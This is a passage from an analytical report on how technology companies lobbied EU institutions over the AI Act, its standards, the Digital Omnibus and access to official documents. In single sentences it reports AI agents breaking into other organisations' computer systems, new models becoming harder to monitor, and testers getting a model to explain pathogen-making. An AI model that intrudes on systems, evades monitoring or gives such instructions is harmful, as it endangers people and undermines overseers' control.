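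The Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that more than 200 experts take part, so the search missed over a quarter of them. If there were exactly 200, the corporate share would be between 39%, if none of the missing 57 worked for a company or consultancy, and 68%, if all of them did. Corporate Europe Observatory sees no reason to expect a bias in who mentions the committee online. But consultants have a stronger commercial motive to advertise such work than trade union officials do, so 55% may be somewhat high. The Commission accepts that industry is in the majority and regards this as normal for highly technical standards. It also says that civil society has more experts on this committee than in work on other safety rules.

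The number of people arguing for a position matters in the working groups, which draft the standards by consensus. National delegations then vote on the drafts. A company with offices in several countries can join several national bodies and argue the same position in each, which a small firm cannot do. One expert described people from seven countries making similar points and then turning out to have the same line manager. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. Heads of delegation have to present the position their national body agreed, but one anonymous committee expert said they could still influence others by how they presented it. The EU pays for four organisations to represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment, but these have no vote.

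Companies can also gain influence by supplying the first draft. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a long-time participant, said that drafting often starts with an empty page and that companies with an existing internal policy can offer it as the starting text. Large companies also wanted JTC 21 to take over ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on managing AI that a Microsoft employee had edited. Other experts objected that the standard concerned risks to the organisation, such as lost profit, whereas the AI Act concerns risks to people. The Commission agrees that the standard does not fit the Act. JTC 21 decided to go through the standard line by line and diverge where necessary, rather than take it over as the companies wanted, but the dispute delayed that part of the work by over a year.

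These figures provide little direct evidence about general-purpose models. The Commission made its request in May 2023, before the Act had final rules on such models, and the ten subjects it named, such as risk management and human oversight, correspond to the duties for high-risk systems. The count is better evidence of who would probably write standards for general-purpose models if CEN and CENELEC were given that task too.

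### The Digital Omnibus

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025. Part of the package amends the AI Act, and the rest amends laws on data and privacy, chiefly the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The Council gave the AI amendments final approval on 29 June 2026. A week later, the data amendments had only reached a draft report in the Parliament, which supported simplification while keeping strong privacy safeguards, according to the Advertising Information Group's *AIG Newsletter 6 July 2026* (2026).

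In January 2026, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* compared passages of the proposal with what companies and trade associations had asked for. Many of the industry quotations came from replies to the Commission's open consultation, and others from papers in the German lobby register and a letter to the Danish government, which chaired the Council at the time. The analysis found three matches on the AI Act.

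| Commission's proposal | What industry had asked for | How close the match is |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that judge their own system not to be high-risk no longer have to register it | Dot Europe, a trade association, asked for exactly this. DigitalEurope wanted to abolish the registration of AI systems altogether | Close to Dot Europe's request, and less than DigitalEurope's |
| Duties for high-risk systems start almost a year and a half later | DigitalEurope wanted at least 12 months after standards appear. Meta wanted to pause the whole Act | Close for high-risk systems, but the Commission did not pause the Act |
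| Companies may use sensitive personal data more widely to find and correct bias | Google and the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, wanted this for all AI systems and general-purpose models | Same direction, but the passage that the groups quote covers only high-risk systems |

### What the matches can prove

The comparison is good evidence that companies wanted much of what the Commission proposed, but weaker evidence that they caused the Commission to propose it. The two groups looked for requests that the Commission had met and did not count those it had turned down, so their analysis cannot show how much industry got of what it wanted. For example, the Commission did not fully meet Meta's request for a pause or DigitalEurope's request to abolish registration.

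Some of the Commission's proposals also match companies' requests less closely than others. The Commission proposed that companies could refuse a person's request for their own data if the person "abuses" the right for purposes other than data protection. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl trace this to a paper that Google sent to the German government in August 2025. Google's suggested wording would also have made refusals easier, but it would have allowed them when a request took disproportionate effort, rather than because of the person's motive. DigitalEurope's request on pseudonymised data, where a code replaces a person's name, came much closer to the Commission's text.

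Other interests lobbied for similar changes. The two groups themselves think that insurers, not technology companies, were decisive in weakening the GDPR's limits on automated decisions. The German government also lobbied for several changes to the GDPR. It is hard to say whether it did so because of Google or for its own reasons, as it was with the French and German positions on foundation models in 2023.

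The delay to the high-risk rules also had a practical reason, since companies could not follow standards that JTC 21 had not finished. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that large companies had deliberately slowed the committee, which would make those companies partly responsible for the delay. But the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 could have arisen because companies that sell worldwide want one standard everywhere.

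The Commission says it was simplifying its rules. In a progress report on the first seven months of 2025, the technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the Commission was running a "stress-test" of its digital laws to ensure that they remained effective and efficient. Her mandate to simplify predated Google's August paper. The Commission also argued that simpler rules would make Europe more competitive. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl reply that the main winners would be American companies that already dominate the market. This is a fair objection to the policy, but officials could have been wrong about competitiveness without any company persuading them.

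The question cannot be answered from the dates either. Companies had campaigned against the AI Act throughout 2025, so an official who began the year undecided would have heard their arguments many times by July. The Business and Human Rights Centre invited Google, Meta and Microsoft to respond to the analysis, but they did not.

The lobbying continued in the Parliament. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl counted 38 meetings between Meta and MEPs from three groups on the right and far right after the 2024 elections, compared with one in the whole previous term. The Omnibus was a main topic. The increase is probably real, but the comparison exaggerates it, because the Parliament extended the duty to declare meetings to all MEPs only late in the previous term. The two organisations also describe all 38 meetings as being with the far right, although some were with the European Conservatives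 and Reformists, whose members range from mainstream conservatives to nationalists.

### Which changes reached general-purpose models

The adopted AI amendments mostly concern products. EUbusiness' summary, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), lists no change to the duties that providers of general-purpose models have had since August 2025.

| Change | Effect on providers of general-purpose models |
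|---|---|
| Clearer powers for the AI Office over systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model | Direct, since this covers products such as ChatGPT |
| Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | Applies to products, including a provider's own image generator |
| Extra time, until 2 December 2026, for existing systems to start marking AI-generated content | Applies to products that generate content |
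| Later start for many high-risk duties | Only if the provider also sells a high-risk system |
| Less overlap with the laws on machinery, toys and medical devices | Little or none |

A provider like OpenAI will deal mainly with the AI Office rather than with authorities in 27 countries, though national authorities keep some powers over systems built on a company's own model, for example where the police, courts or banks use them. The AI Office has more expertise than most national authorities, so this could make supervision stricter. But it also lets companies concentrate their lobbying on one office, which large providers already meet in the Taskforce.

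The new ban on sexual images made the rules tougher. Existing systems got extra time beyond 2 August 2026 before they had to mark AI-generated content, which loosened the rules, though by less than the Commission had proposed. The ban and the refusal to pause the rules for general-purpose models make it hard to call the AI half of the Omnibus a simple victory for model providers. Companies that make or use high-risk systems, including some model providers, gained most. For instance, organisations that must assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights now have until 2 December 2027.

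The change that would help model providers most is in the data half of the Commission's proposals, which the EU had not adopted by July 2026. It would add an article to the GDPR letting companies train AI on personal data as a "legitimate interest", without asking people first, though people could still opt out. According to Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, almost every technology company and trade association lobbied for this. Europe's data protection authorities had already accepted in a non-binding opinion that legitimate interest could apply to AI training, so the article would partly confirm current practice. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, wanted the article because a law would give more certainty than an opinion.

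### Enforcement and the push for industry-led standards

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its enforcement powers. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their safety duties. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler describes supervision up to then as very cooperative. His firm represents providers in the EU, so he has seen this supervision first-hand, but from the providers' side.

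While the chairs were drafting the Code, providers could choose whether to share information. They can now be fined for withholding the same information in response to these requests, so their expert knowledge is less useful for gaining access to policymakers.

In the weeks after the first requests, several developers called for the industry to take a larger part in writing safety standards. AI agents had recently broken into other organisations' computer systems, and governments were asking questions. *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic argued that industry practices change quickly enough to deal with such risks and that common standards could prevent a "race to the bottom" between companies. They also wanted governments to oversee this work.

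Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been privately discussing a joint standards body, The Information reported in September in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The body would be modelled on FINRA, a private American organisation that writes and enforces rules for stockbrokers under government supervision. By the end of the month the companies had reportedly settled on a name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They had at first wanted federal oversight, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against the idea, according to Gold (2026) in *Top AI companies have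 discussed creating their own standards body*.

An American body's standards would have no automatic force in the EU. But a provider could present them to the AI Office as its own way of complying, or companies could bring them to a European committee as a first draft. Shrishak's point about the empty page would apply, because a regulator or committee without its own draft would find it easier to amend the companies' text than to write one. The developers may also sincerely want common safety rules, since being careful alone would put each of them at a disadvantage. That motive would lead to the same proposal as a wish to shape the EU's rules.

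In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their safety incidents, including how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Three non-profits, The Future Society, Pour Demain and CeSIA, wrote to EU leaders asking for full enforcement, including fines and removal of models from the market. They warned that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. The AI Office can demand answers, but to tell whether they are complete it still needs either its own testers or the companies' cooperation.

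## What requests for official documents reveal and withhold

The Commission can now fine model providers that withhold information from it. People outside the institutions can only request papers that officials already hold, under Regulation 1049/2001 or a national freedom-of-information law. Such requests led to the release of OpenAI's 2022 paper and the papers that Google, Microsoft and Meta sent to the Swedish government, but many requesters get much less.

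### Seven national governments

Vidal and a colleague, Nasir Muftić, spent over a year asking seven European governments for records of their meetings and correspondence with large technology companies about AI (Vidal, 2025). The German freedom-of-information platform FragDenStaat published the results. The governments admitted to many meetings with companies such as Google, Meta and Microsoft. Most ministries replied, but many sent incomplete or heavily redacted records, and a few documents were blacked out except for a couple of words.

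Vidal describes the answers of six ministries in five countries:

| Ministry | Answer | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| UK, business and trade | Redacted records | Officials' personal data and companies' commercial interests |
| UK, science and technology | No records | Answering would cost more than the legal limit |
| Germany, Chancellery | Objected to the request | Extensive work, for which it might charge a fee |
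| Ireland, enterprise | Redacted records | Commercial interests, and companies' expectation of confidentiality |
| Spain, economy and digital | No minutes | Minutes are internal notes, which the transparency law does not cover |
| Denmark, digital government | Confirmed the meetings but sent no minutes | Officials had not taken any |

Requesters can narrow a request if they are told it would cost too much to answer, and they can appeal redactions. They have no remedy for the Danish answer, because officials never wrote any minutes to release. The Spanish answer is nearly as bad for anyone studying lobbying, since minutes are the most likely record of what a company asked for.

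Vidal gives no response times for individual governments. In 2025, the British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology took about eight weeks to answer a narrower request about five meetings held by Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, including ones with Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. It released part of the material, according to its *Response* (2025). The requester could list the meetings by date because the UK publishes a list of them. Where a government publishes no such list, requesters have to ask for everything on AI, and officials can then refuse because of the cost.

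Even partial releases can be informative. The Currency's *OpenAI and Ireland* (2025) used Irish records to show that OpenAI's representatives met enterprise department officials at a dinner in Galway in September 2024 and at a formal meeting in early October. The company wanted to make the case for its technology and find out how Ireland would enforce the AI Act. By contrast, the German Chancellery and digital ministry told the news site T-Online that they generally do not disclose what they discuss in such talks, according to osna.fm's *Sam Altman Meets German Government Five Times Amid Digital Sovereignty Concerns*.

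Vidal considers the EU institutions' meetings with industry relatively accessible. This matters for the AI Act because Mistral and Aleph Alpha did their most important lobbying in Paris and Berlin. France is not among the five countries Vidal names.

### A request to the AI Office

In December 2025 a researcher studying public participation in EU policy asked the AI Office who had taken part in drafting the Code of Practice. The request covered lists of the organisations and individual experts in each drafting round, participant survey results, documents on the tasks of Wavestone and Intellera, and the submissions on systemic risk from summer 2024.

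| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5 December 2025 | The researcher sent the request |
| 8 December | The Commission registered it, with a reply due by 8 January |
| 8 January 2026 | The Commission extended the deadline to 29 January because it had to consult several departments |
| 29 January | The Commission missed the extended deadline and apologised |
| 10 February | The Commission asked the researcher to explain the purpose of the request and cut it to 15 documents |
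| Later | The Commission sent three messages with 17 attachments in all |

The February letter did at least list the kinds of documents the Commission held, including a list of all participants, minutes of five workshops, about 1,000 feedback forms on the three drafts, and eight reports and contract papers. The civil society participants who spoke to Corporate Europe Observatory said they had never received minutes of the providers' workshops. If these were the five workshops in the letter, the AI Office had written the minutes but not passed them on. The reports and contract papers could also resolve differing accounts of what the consultants did.

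The researcher argued that the limit of 15 documents had no basis in EU law and offered to wait longer in return for more documents. The rules that the European Commission adopted in December 2024 do not allow this trade. Officials can negotiate the number and content of the documents in a large request but not the time limits, and they may not release documents in batches. If the two sides fail to agree, the Commission can reduce the request on its own, as long as it has studied the alternatives and explains its choice in detail.

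If each of the 17 attachments was a single document, the researcher received less than 2% of the roughly 1,000 documents on the revised list. The true share could be higher, because one file can hold many documents, or lower, because some attachments were probably cover letters. The Commission had a practical reason to want a smaller request, since hundreds of people and organisations wrote the feedback forms and it may have had to consult many of them.

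### Matching a company's words to a rule

Anyone who had the feedback forms could compare each company's comments with the next draft of the Code. Researchers recently made this kind of comparison for an EU rule outside the AI Act, on the energy use of data centres.

The Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 requires data centres to disclose their energy and water use, unless the information is a trade or business secret. In 2024 the Commission drafted a delegated act (a detailed rule adopted under an existing law) to put this into practice. Microsoft and the trade association DigitalEurope submitted identical amendments that would make all information on individual data centres confidential, so the public would see only combined figures. AlgorithmWatch's *Copy, paste, govern*, based on joint research with Corporate Europe Observatory, compares the amendments with the adopted act and finds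 them almost unchanged in Recital 12 and Article 5(5).

This match in wording is much stronger evidence than the comparison of the Digital Omnibus with industry's requests, because two people can independently want the same policy but are unlikely to write the same sentences. The match does not explain why officials accepted the amendments. They may already have wanted to protect company data and found the ready-made text convenient, as Hall and Deardorff's theory would predict.

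The companies also lobbied against document requests. Microsoft warned that NGOs could use them to obtain data on individual data centres, and DigitalEurope objected to the risk of publication after "access requests from competitors and NGOs". The amendments included a clause to prevent this, which the Commission's April 2026 draft of a new act largely keeps. Technology companies in Germany have cited the clause as a reason to treat the same data as a business secret there.

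The clause may not be lawful, because the directive makes publication the default and a delegated act is not supposed to contradict the law it implements. Legal experts told the journalists' group Investigate Europe that the clause "clearly seems not to be in line" with EU transparency rules, according to Privacy International's *How New EU Access to Documents Rules Can Reduce Transparency*.

### How often requests succeed

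The European Commission's *Report from the Commission* (2026) gives figures for all policy areas. The department that includes the AI Office received about 360 first requests in 2025, or 5.6% of the total.

| | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| First requests | 8,420 | 6,434 |
| Requests for a review of the first answer | 355 | 697 |

Requesters asked for a review about twice as often in 2025, although they made a quarter fewer requests. They may be getting worse answers, or they may have become more persistent.

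In 2025 the Commission fully released 28.5% of the requested documents, partly released 48.7%, and refused the rest. When requesters asked for a review, they gained further access to about two-thirds of the documents. People are more likely to appeal when they have a good case, so the Commission would probably reverse a smaller share of its other refusals. Still, its first answer is often too restrictive.

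Personal data accounted for 54.6% of the exceptions the Commission used in its first answers, followed by commercial interests (13.9%), public security (6.1%) and decisions still under way (5.5%). A requester will therefore often receive a lobbying paper without the sender's name. The personal data exception could also keep the names of individual experts off a list of participants in the Code.

A newspaper's request for correspondence between Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, and executives of Meta, Google and Amazon shows how the commercial exception can work. Roberto Viola, the top official in her department, refused the request in May 2025 because release could "undermine their commercial interests". After an appeal, the Commission released the letters a year after the original request, as The Irish Times' *The European Commission does not want you to read this article* (2026)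 reports.

The passages that The Irish Times published contain no obvious trade secrets. Nick Clegg, then Meta's top lobbyist, complained of a "growing disconnect" between European leaders' hopes for AI and regulators' slow approach to it. Google mentioned its data centre in Finland, Virkkunen's home country. Clegg wrote on 20 December 2024, the day after the chairs published the second draft of the Code, but his email became public only months after the Code was final.

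A Commission spokesman told the paper that the Commission receives about 700 requests a year and releases documents in nearly 80% of cases. The figure of 700 matches only the number of reviews. The 80% figure is close to the share of documents that the Commission releases at the first stage, but most of those are released only in part.

### Court rulings and the rules of December 2024

Campaigners say the Commission tightened its rules on document access because it kept losing in court. Privacy International links the new rules to the General Court's ruling of 14 May 2025 on Ursula von der Leyen's text messages with the head of Pfizer, but the Commission had already adopted the rules on 4 December 2024. The Commission may still have had the case in mind, since the court had held its hearing three weeks before the Commission adopted the rules.

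EU institutions had already lost cases over access to documents. According to Statewatch, the General Court held in 2018 that institutions cannot presume that the tables used in trilogues are secret. The fourth column of these tables contains the compromise text, which shows what negotiators are conceding while outsiders can still object. In July 2024 the same court annulled part of the Commission's refusal to give fuller access to its vaccine contracts. The Commission appealed, and the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, suspended part of that ruling until it had decided the appeal.

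The Commission gives a different reason for the new rules, saying in its report on 2024, available on EU Monitor, that they improve the "clarity, predictability and consistency" of its policy. An internal briefing note from November 2024, seen by Privacy International, describes the list of documents presumed secret as a summary of existing case law.

The Commission is partly right about the case law. EU Law Analysis (2025) points out that the courts have accepted presumptions of secrecy for many documents that do not concern legislation, including competition files. But no court had accepted one for the Digital Markets Act or the Digital Services Act when the Commission put them on the list.

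A presumption reverses the burden of proof. Normally an official has to look at each document and explain what harm its release would do. For documents on the list, the requester has to show an overriding public interest in papers they have not seen. In 2024 Privacy International asked for the papers that consultancies and lobbying firms had submitted for large technology companies in merger cases. The Commission refused everything, including documents about Privacy International's own communications with it. If the Commission treats AI Office investigations in the same way, a provider's lobbying papers could become secret once officials put them in a case file. The rules set no end date for the presumption on such files.

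The list also includes bids for public contracts, so the Commission could presume that Wavestone's and Intellera's answers about conflicts of interest are secret too.

Access Info, the former Parliament official Emilio de Capitani and the law professor Päivi Leino-Sandberg have asked the General Court to annul parts of the Commission's new rules on access to documents. One objection in Access Info's *Joint legal challenge filed against European Commission’s new access to documents rules* (2025) is to a narrower definition of "legislative documents", which institutions must make directly accessible. The definition could matter for the Code. In October 2025 the General Court confirmed its strict standard for withholding papers on draft laws, according to CEDIE's *Reasserting Transparency Standards in EU Legislative Procedures*. The Code did not go through the legislative procedure, so the Commission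 can argue that this standard does not apply to it.

According to Delarue's *New Commission rules undermine public access to environmental information*, the Commission changed its rules on document access in December 2024, the same month it adopted decisions on lobbying meetings that campaigners welcomed. Campaigners learned of the access changes only in late January 2025, when officials began citing them in refusals.

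In July 2025 the Commission refused to reconsider the rules, saying it had acted within its powers. After the Pfizer ruling, it did accept that it must record text messages that officials use for work, according to ClientEarth (2025). Under the EU General Court's *Judgment of the General Court* (2025), courts presume that the Commission is telling the truth when it says it does not hold a document, but requesters can rebut this with evidence that the document existed. The Commission must then give a plausible explanation. Requesters are therefore in a much better position if they can show that a company sent a paper than if they only suspect it.

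In 2025, the General Court decided six document access cases involving the Commission, which won one, lost two outright and lost three in part. The court does not appear to have ruled yet on the challenges to the document access rules, and press freedom groups were still asking von der Leyen to revoke the rules when they wrote to her in October 2026.

### The case for secrecy

Companies have a good claim to secrecy for some of what they give regulators. A provider's technical documentation, for example, may describe training methods that a competitor could copy. This claim became stronger in August 2026, when the AI Office gained the power to demand such information, because companies now have less choice about what they hand over. The claim is much weaker for a position paper, which a company writes to change a rule that affects other people.

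Officials can also go too far in protecting business documents. In November 2026 the Ombudswoman found maladministration in a case about the Commission's refusal to release documents related to a mining company's application for a lithium project (European Ombudsman, *Commission’s refusal to give public access to lithium mining project application*, 2026).

Security is a better reason to withhold information about AI models than about most products. A test report might describe how testers got a model to explain how to make a pathogen, which readers could copy. But the public does not need that report to judge a provider's lobbying. A company can argue against compulsory outside testing without revealing dangerous details, and if it does include any, officials can black them out and release the rest.

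Officials also need room to disagree in private and try out ideas they later drop. If they expected every note to become public within weeks, they might stop taking notes, and more requesters would get the answer the Danish ministry gave. This is a strong argument for protecting internal discussions until the Commission has made a decision, but it does not apply to papers from lobbyists, which are not part of those discussions.

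It is also an argument for delaying release, but under the Commission's rules on drafts and unregistered emails, there may be nothing left to release once the decision is made. The European Ombudsman has suggested that the Commission keep any requested document until all challenges to a refusal are over, even one it would not otherwise have to register.

Journalists and a media outlet complained to the Ombudsman after the Council refused them papers on the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act. In both cases her office found that the Council had not sufficiently shown how release would do serious harm. The Brussels Times reports that the requesters eventually got the papers, but too late to use them in the public debate.

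## Does a formal role replace informal lobbying?

Model providers had no special role in the procedure while the EU negotiated the AI Act, but they had their own workshops while the chairs drafted the Code of Practice. The workshops may have displaced private lobbying, meaning that providers did less of it during the drafting than they would have without the workshops, or complemented it, meaning that they did more.

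### The cases side by side

| Episode | Developers' formal role | Informal lobbying on record | Through whom | What the public could see at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions on the AI Act, 2022 to June 2023 | Open consultations, held in 2020 and 2021 | Private meetings, OpenAI's and Google's papers | Commission officials, MEPs, national governments | Some MEPs' and senior officials' meetings, but no papers |
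| Trilogue, June to December 2023 | None in the EU, but Mistral, Google and Meta had people on a French advisory committee | Papers, ministerial meetings, a dinner with Macron | Mostly national governments | Some MEPs' and senior officials' meetings |
| Drafting of the Code, September 2024 to July 2025 | Workshops with the chairs before the first draft and after every draft | Private meetings, confidential papers, hints about not signing | Commission officials, national governments, trade associations | Meetings with senior officials, with minutes from January 2025 |
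| Digital Omnibus, 2025 to June 2026 | Open consultation | Papers and meetings | MEPs, the German and Danish governments | MEPs' meetings, consultation replies, papers in the German lobby register |
| Applying the Code, since January 2026 | Seats on the Signatory Taskforce | Anthropic's meetings with the Commission, which may have been closer to supervision | Commission officials | Little beyond high-level accounts of Taskforce meetings |

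Developers had informal contact with officials in every episode, so the workshops did not fully replace informal lobbying, though they may have reduced it. Nobody knows how many private meetings the providers would have sought if they had been able to submit only written comments, like most other participants.

There are some signs that the formal role complements informal lobbying by giving companies more to lobby about. At its private meeting in January 2025, Google complained about the drafting procedure. Google and Microsoft quoted the second draft in their papers to governments. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a lobbying paper in the German parliament's register, also criticises the second draft, warning of "overly prescriptive, unnecessary and possibly dangerous rules".

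But the AI Office published that draft, so a company without a seat could have written the same papers. The papers show that a drafting procedure gives companies something to lobby about, but they don't show that a privileged place in it makes companies lobby more. Access to unpublished text would be better evidence, but Nemitz and Oueslati give too few details of the access they describe.

Providers with a formal seat might also keep lobbying privately because private talks are confidential. For *Can informal lobbying be responsible?*, Levasier (2024) interviewed 27 lobbyists and 16 journalists who had worked on an EU law about biofuels. The lobbyists used informal contact to follow political developments and to negotiate policy options in confidence before the official talks. A provider could hardly do this in a workshop with its competitors in the room. However, the interviews can't show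 whether lobbyists with a formal seat use less private contact.

### What else changed

Several other things changed between 2022 and 2025 that could have led companies to lobby more, whether or not they had a seat.

The rules came to matter more to developers. In 2022 they faced only a proposal that might never have covered their models, but by 2025 it had become a binding law with large fines, and more models had crossed the computing threshold for the heavier duties. However, the companies stood to gain most from lobbying in 2023, when governments were still discussing whether to have binding duties at all.

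The digital industry's lobbying budgets and staff grew too, and companies with more lobbyists would probably have sought more meetings even without the workshops.

Then three changes came within two months, in the middle of the drafting:

- A new Commission took office on 1 December 2024, and companies had reason to introduce themselves to its members.
- The Commission's new disclosure rules applied from 1 January 2025.
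- Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January, and his administration opposed European regulation of American technology companies.

The jump in published meetings in early 2025 could come from the Commission's new rules, Trump's return or the workshops. The new rules do not explain the 20% rise in American companies' meetings with MEPs after Trump's return. The workshops are also a weak explanation for that rise, since they began three months before he returned.

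It is also hard to compare what companies and officials discussed before and after January 2025. The European Ombudsman opened an inquiry in 2024 into a complaint that the Commission did not always document what its most senior people discussed with lobbyists. Minutes from 2025 may therefore reveal arguments that companies had been making for years.

Campaigners' choices also affect the record. Gorwa, Lechowski and Schneiß (2024) note in *Platform lobbying* that watchdog groups tend to report on controversial moments when companies seem to have got their way, and less on lobbying that fails. Corporate Europe Observatory investigated the trilogue of 2023 and the drafting of the Code up to April 2025. Much less is known about the months between the final deal on the Act and the start of the drafting, the natural period to compare with the drafting. Lobbying may look lighter in those months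 only because nobody investigated it.

The companies that the AI Office gave workshops to were also the ones with the most to gain from lobbying. Selection was also uneven in the Commission's expert groups. Among nearly 3,000 organisations studied across more than 800 groups, those with more resources were more likely to have a seat. They can also afford more private meetings, so the same companies would have both formal roles and private meetings even if one had no effect on the other.

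### Lobbying on other EU laws

Companies also used both formal and informal channels to lobby on the Digital Services Act. The Commission held an open consultation on it in the summer of 2020, and 2,863 organisations and individuals responded. Google declared 33 meetings with the Commission that year, 19 of them with Commissioners. Margrethe Vestager, who led the Commission's digital policy, had met Google, Microsoft and Facebook in January and February, months before the consultation opened.

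Google took part in the consultation but also planned to lobby outside it. In October 2020, after the consultation had closed, a French magazine published a leaked plan for the company's campaign. According to Gorwa and colleagues, the plan included putting pressure on Commissioner Thierry Breton, creating conflict between Commission departments and drawing in the US government.

This is good evidence that an open consultation does not replace private lobbying by a company as large as Google. It is weaker evidence about the Code, because the consultation gave Google the same access as everyone else. A company that can question the drafters in a small group has less need for a private meeting than one that has filled in an online form. The 33 meetings also covered everything Google discussed with the Commission, including matters unrelated to the law.

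Spending trends differed among the companies that lobbied on the Digital Services Act. Amazon's declared spending rose from about €1.9 million in 2020 to over €2.7 million in 2022, and Meta spent €8 million in 2022, while Google's spending had stopped growing. All three could take part in the same consultation, so the differences must have had other causes, such as how much each company expected the law to cost it.

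Smaller organisations had less private access. When the European Holiday Home Association asked to meet Vestager during the consultation, her office offered it a meeting with a more junior member of her staff. Such an organisation has more reason to value a formal channel, and a formal role might replace more of its private lobbying because it has less private access to give up.

Formal channels can also be unbalanced. Participants are known for 358 public consultations that EU regulatory agencies held in 2013 and 2014. Regulated companies and their associations made up 86% of participants in the consultations on banking and on energy. Consumer groups, trade unions and other non-business interests made up about 5% of participants across all the agencies, but they held about 12% of the seats on the agencies' advisory committees, where places are reserved. The difference matters for the Code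 because nearly all of its participants used the open channels, while the reserved workshops were mainly for providers.

A formal procedure can also draw in politicians. In *Who benefits from stakeholder consultations?*, Joosen, Leidorf-Tidå and Busuioc (2026) examined 217 technical rules that the EU's three financial supervisory authorities proposed between 2014 and 2019. They compared the consultation on each rule with the number of hearings in which the Parliament's economic committee questioned the authority while the committee could scrutinise the rule. Having about 59 more participants in a consultation was associated with roughly 37% more hearings. Hearings were also more frequent when participants disagreed with one another.

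Formal consultation could indirectly lead to more informal lobbying. When a crowded or contentious consultation catches MEPs' attention, companies have a reason to lobby them as well as the regulator. Something like this may have happened with the Code after the third draft, when MEPs wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner. But Joosen and colleagues measured hearings, not lobbying, and an important rule would attract more comments and more attention from MEPs even if one did not cause the other.

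### A study that would separate the explanations

A better test would compare companies that the AI Office invited to the provider workshops with companies it did not, before and after drafting began in September 2024. Researchers would count each company's monthly informal contacts on AI. Both groups faced the same change of Commission and new disclosure rules, so a difference between their trends would be better evidence of the workshops' effect than a rise in total contacts.

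Suppose, with invented numbers, that the study found this:

| | Monthly contacts per company, before | Monthly contacts per company, after | After divided by before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited providers | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Uninvited companies | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

The providers' informal lobbying rose by half, from 2.0 to 3.0 contacts a month, while the uninvited companies' lobbying rose by 80%. At that rate, the providers would have reached 2.0 × 1.8 = 3.6 contacts a month, so their actual figure was 17% lower. On these numbers, the workshops displaced some informal lobbying, although every company lobbied more than before.

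The uninvited companies could be firms that build products on other companies' models. They had an interest in the Code and could join the plenaries, but had no workshops during the drafting. The comparison is imperfect because some of these firms may have lobbied harder knowing that providers had private sessions with the chairs, which would make the workshops appear to have displaced more lobbying than they did.

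Counting the invited companies' contacts on other digital laws, such as the Digital Markets Act, would provide a second comparison and help with that problem. Growing budgets and American politics would affect those contacts too, but the workshops would not, unless a company moved staff from one law to the other. If both comparisons gave similar results, the finding would be much more convincing.

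Choosing the months to study is difficult. The AI Office invited applications on 30 July 2024, so the study should count August and September separately, because contacts in those months may have been about who would get a seat or how the procedure would work. Starting in 2023 would include the trilogue, when providers had unusual reasons to lobby. That leaves January to July 2024 as the period before the drafting, which includes the European elections and the last months of the old Commission. The study should end in July 2025, because once the duties applied in August it would be harder to tell lobbying from supervision.

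The dates of the drafts can help make up for the short first period. The providers met the chairs in workshops after each draft. If both invited and uninvited companies contacted officials more in the following weeks, the published draft was probably the cause. If only the invited companies did, the workshops would be the more likely cause.

The choice of officials matters just as much. Before 2025 the duty to publish meetings covered Commissioners, their cabinets and Directors-General, according to The Good Lobby, so only their meetings form a consistent series. The 2024 lists omit the AI Office's managers. The workshops were most likely to meet these officials' need for information, so any displacement of lobbying would probably be largest among them. Leaving them out would bias the result towards finding that formal participation complements lobbying. To include them, researchers would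 have to reconstruct their 2024 meetings from calendars and emails obtained through document requests.

The published lists of meetings leave out most formal contact, because meetings that are part of an established procedure are exempt. If the Commission treats the provider workshops as part of such a procedure, researchers can regard the listed meetings as informal. But a company might have replaced meetings with emails and papers, which the lists also leave out.

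The companies' meetings are not independent of one another. If Google meets a Commissioner, Microsoft may ask for a meeting too, and a trade association may then speak for both. *Interest Groups, Bureaucrats and Access to the European Commission* (Wolfes-Wenker) accounts for this by modelling meetings as a network instead of treating each one as a separate event. It uses the wider data available since 2025 to examine how access differs between Commission departments and between ranks of official. The same method would suit a study of the Code.

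Even a well-designed study might include too few meetings to detect a modest effect. Large technology companies held 146 meetings with the Commission in the first half of 2025. If a third of these were about the Code, that would be about eight a month, or an average of roughly one every four months for each of some 30 providers, and a few companies would account for most of them. A study might detect a halving of informal lobbying from such data, but it would not detect a fall of a tenth.

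The study should also look at what companies said. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026), in *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, used a language model to score the written submissions of 348 participants in an early consultation on the EU's AI rules, then compared the scores with the participants' survey answers. Business associations expressed more concern about AI risks in their submissions than in their survey answers. The scores matched the survey answers poorly overall, partly because an organisation can mention a risk often without worrying about it a great deal. So a company's formal comments may be a poor guide to what it asks for in private, and researchers would need the minutes of private meetings to check.

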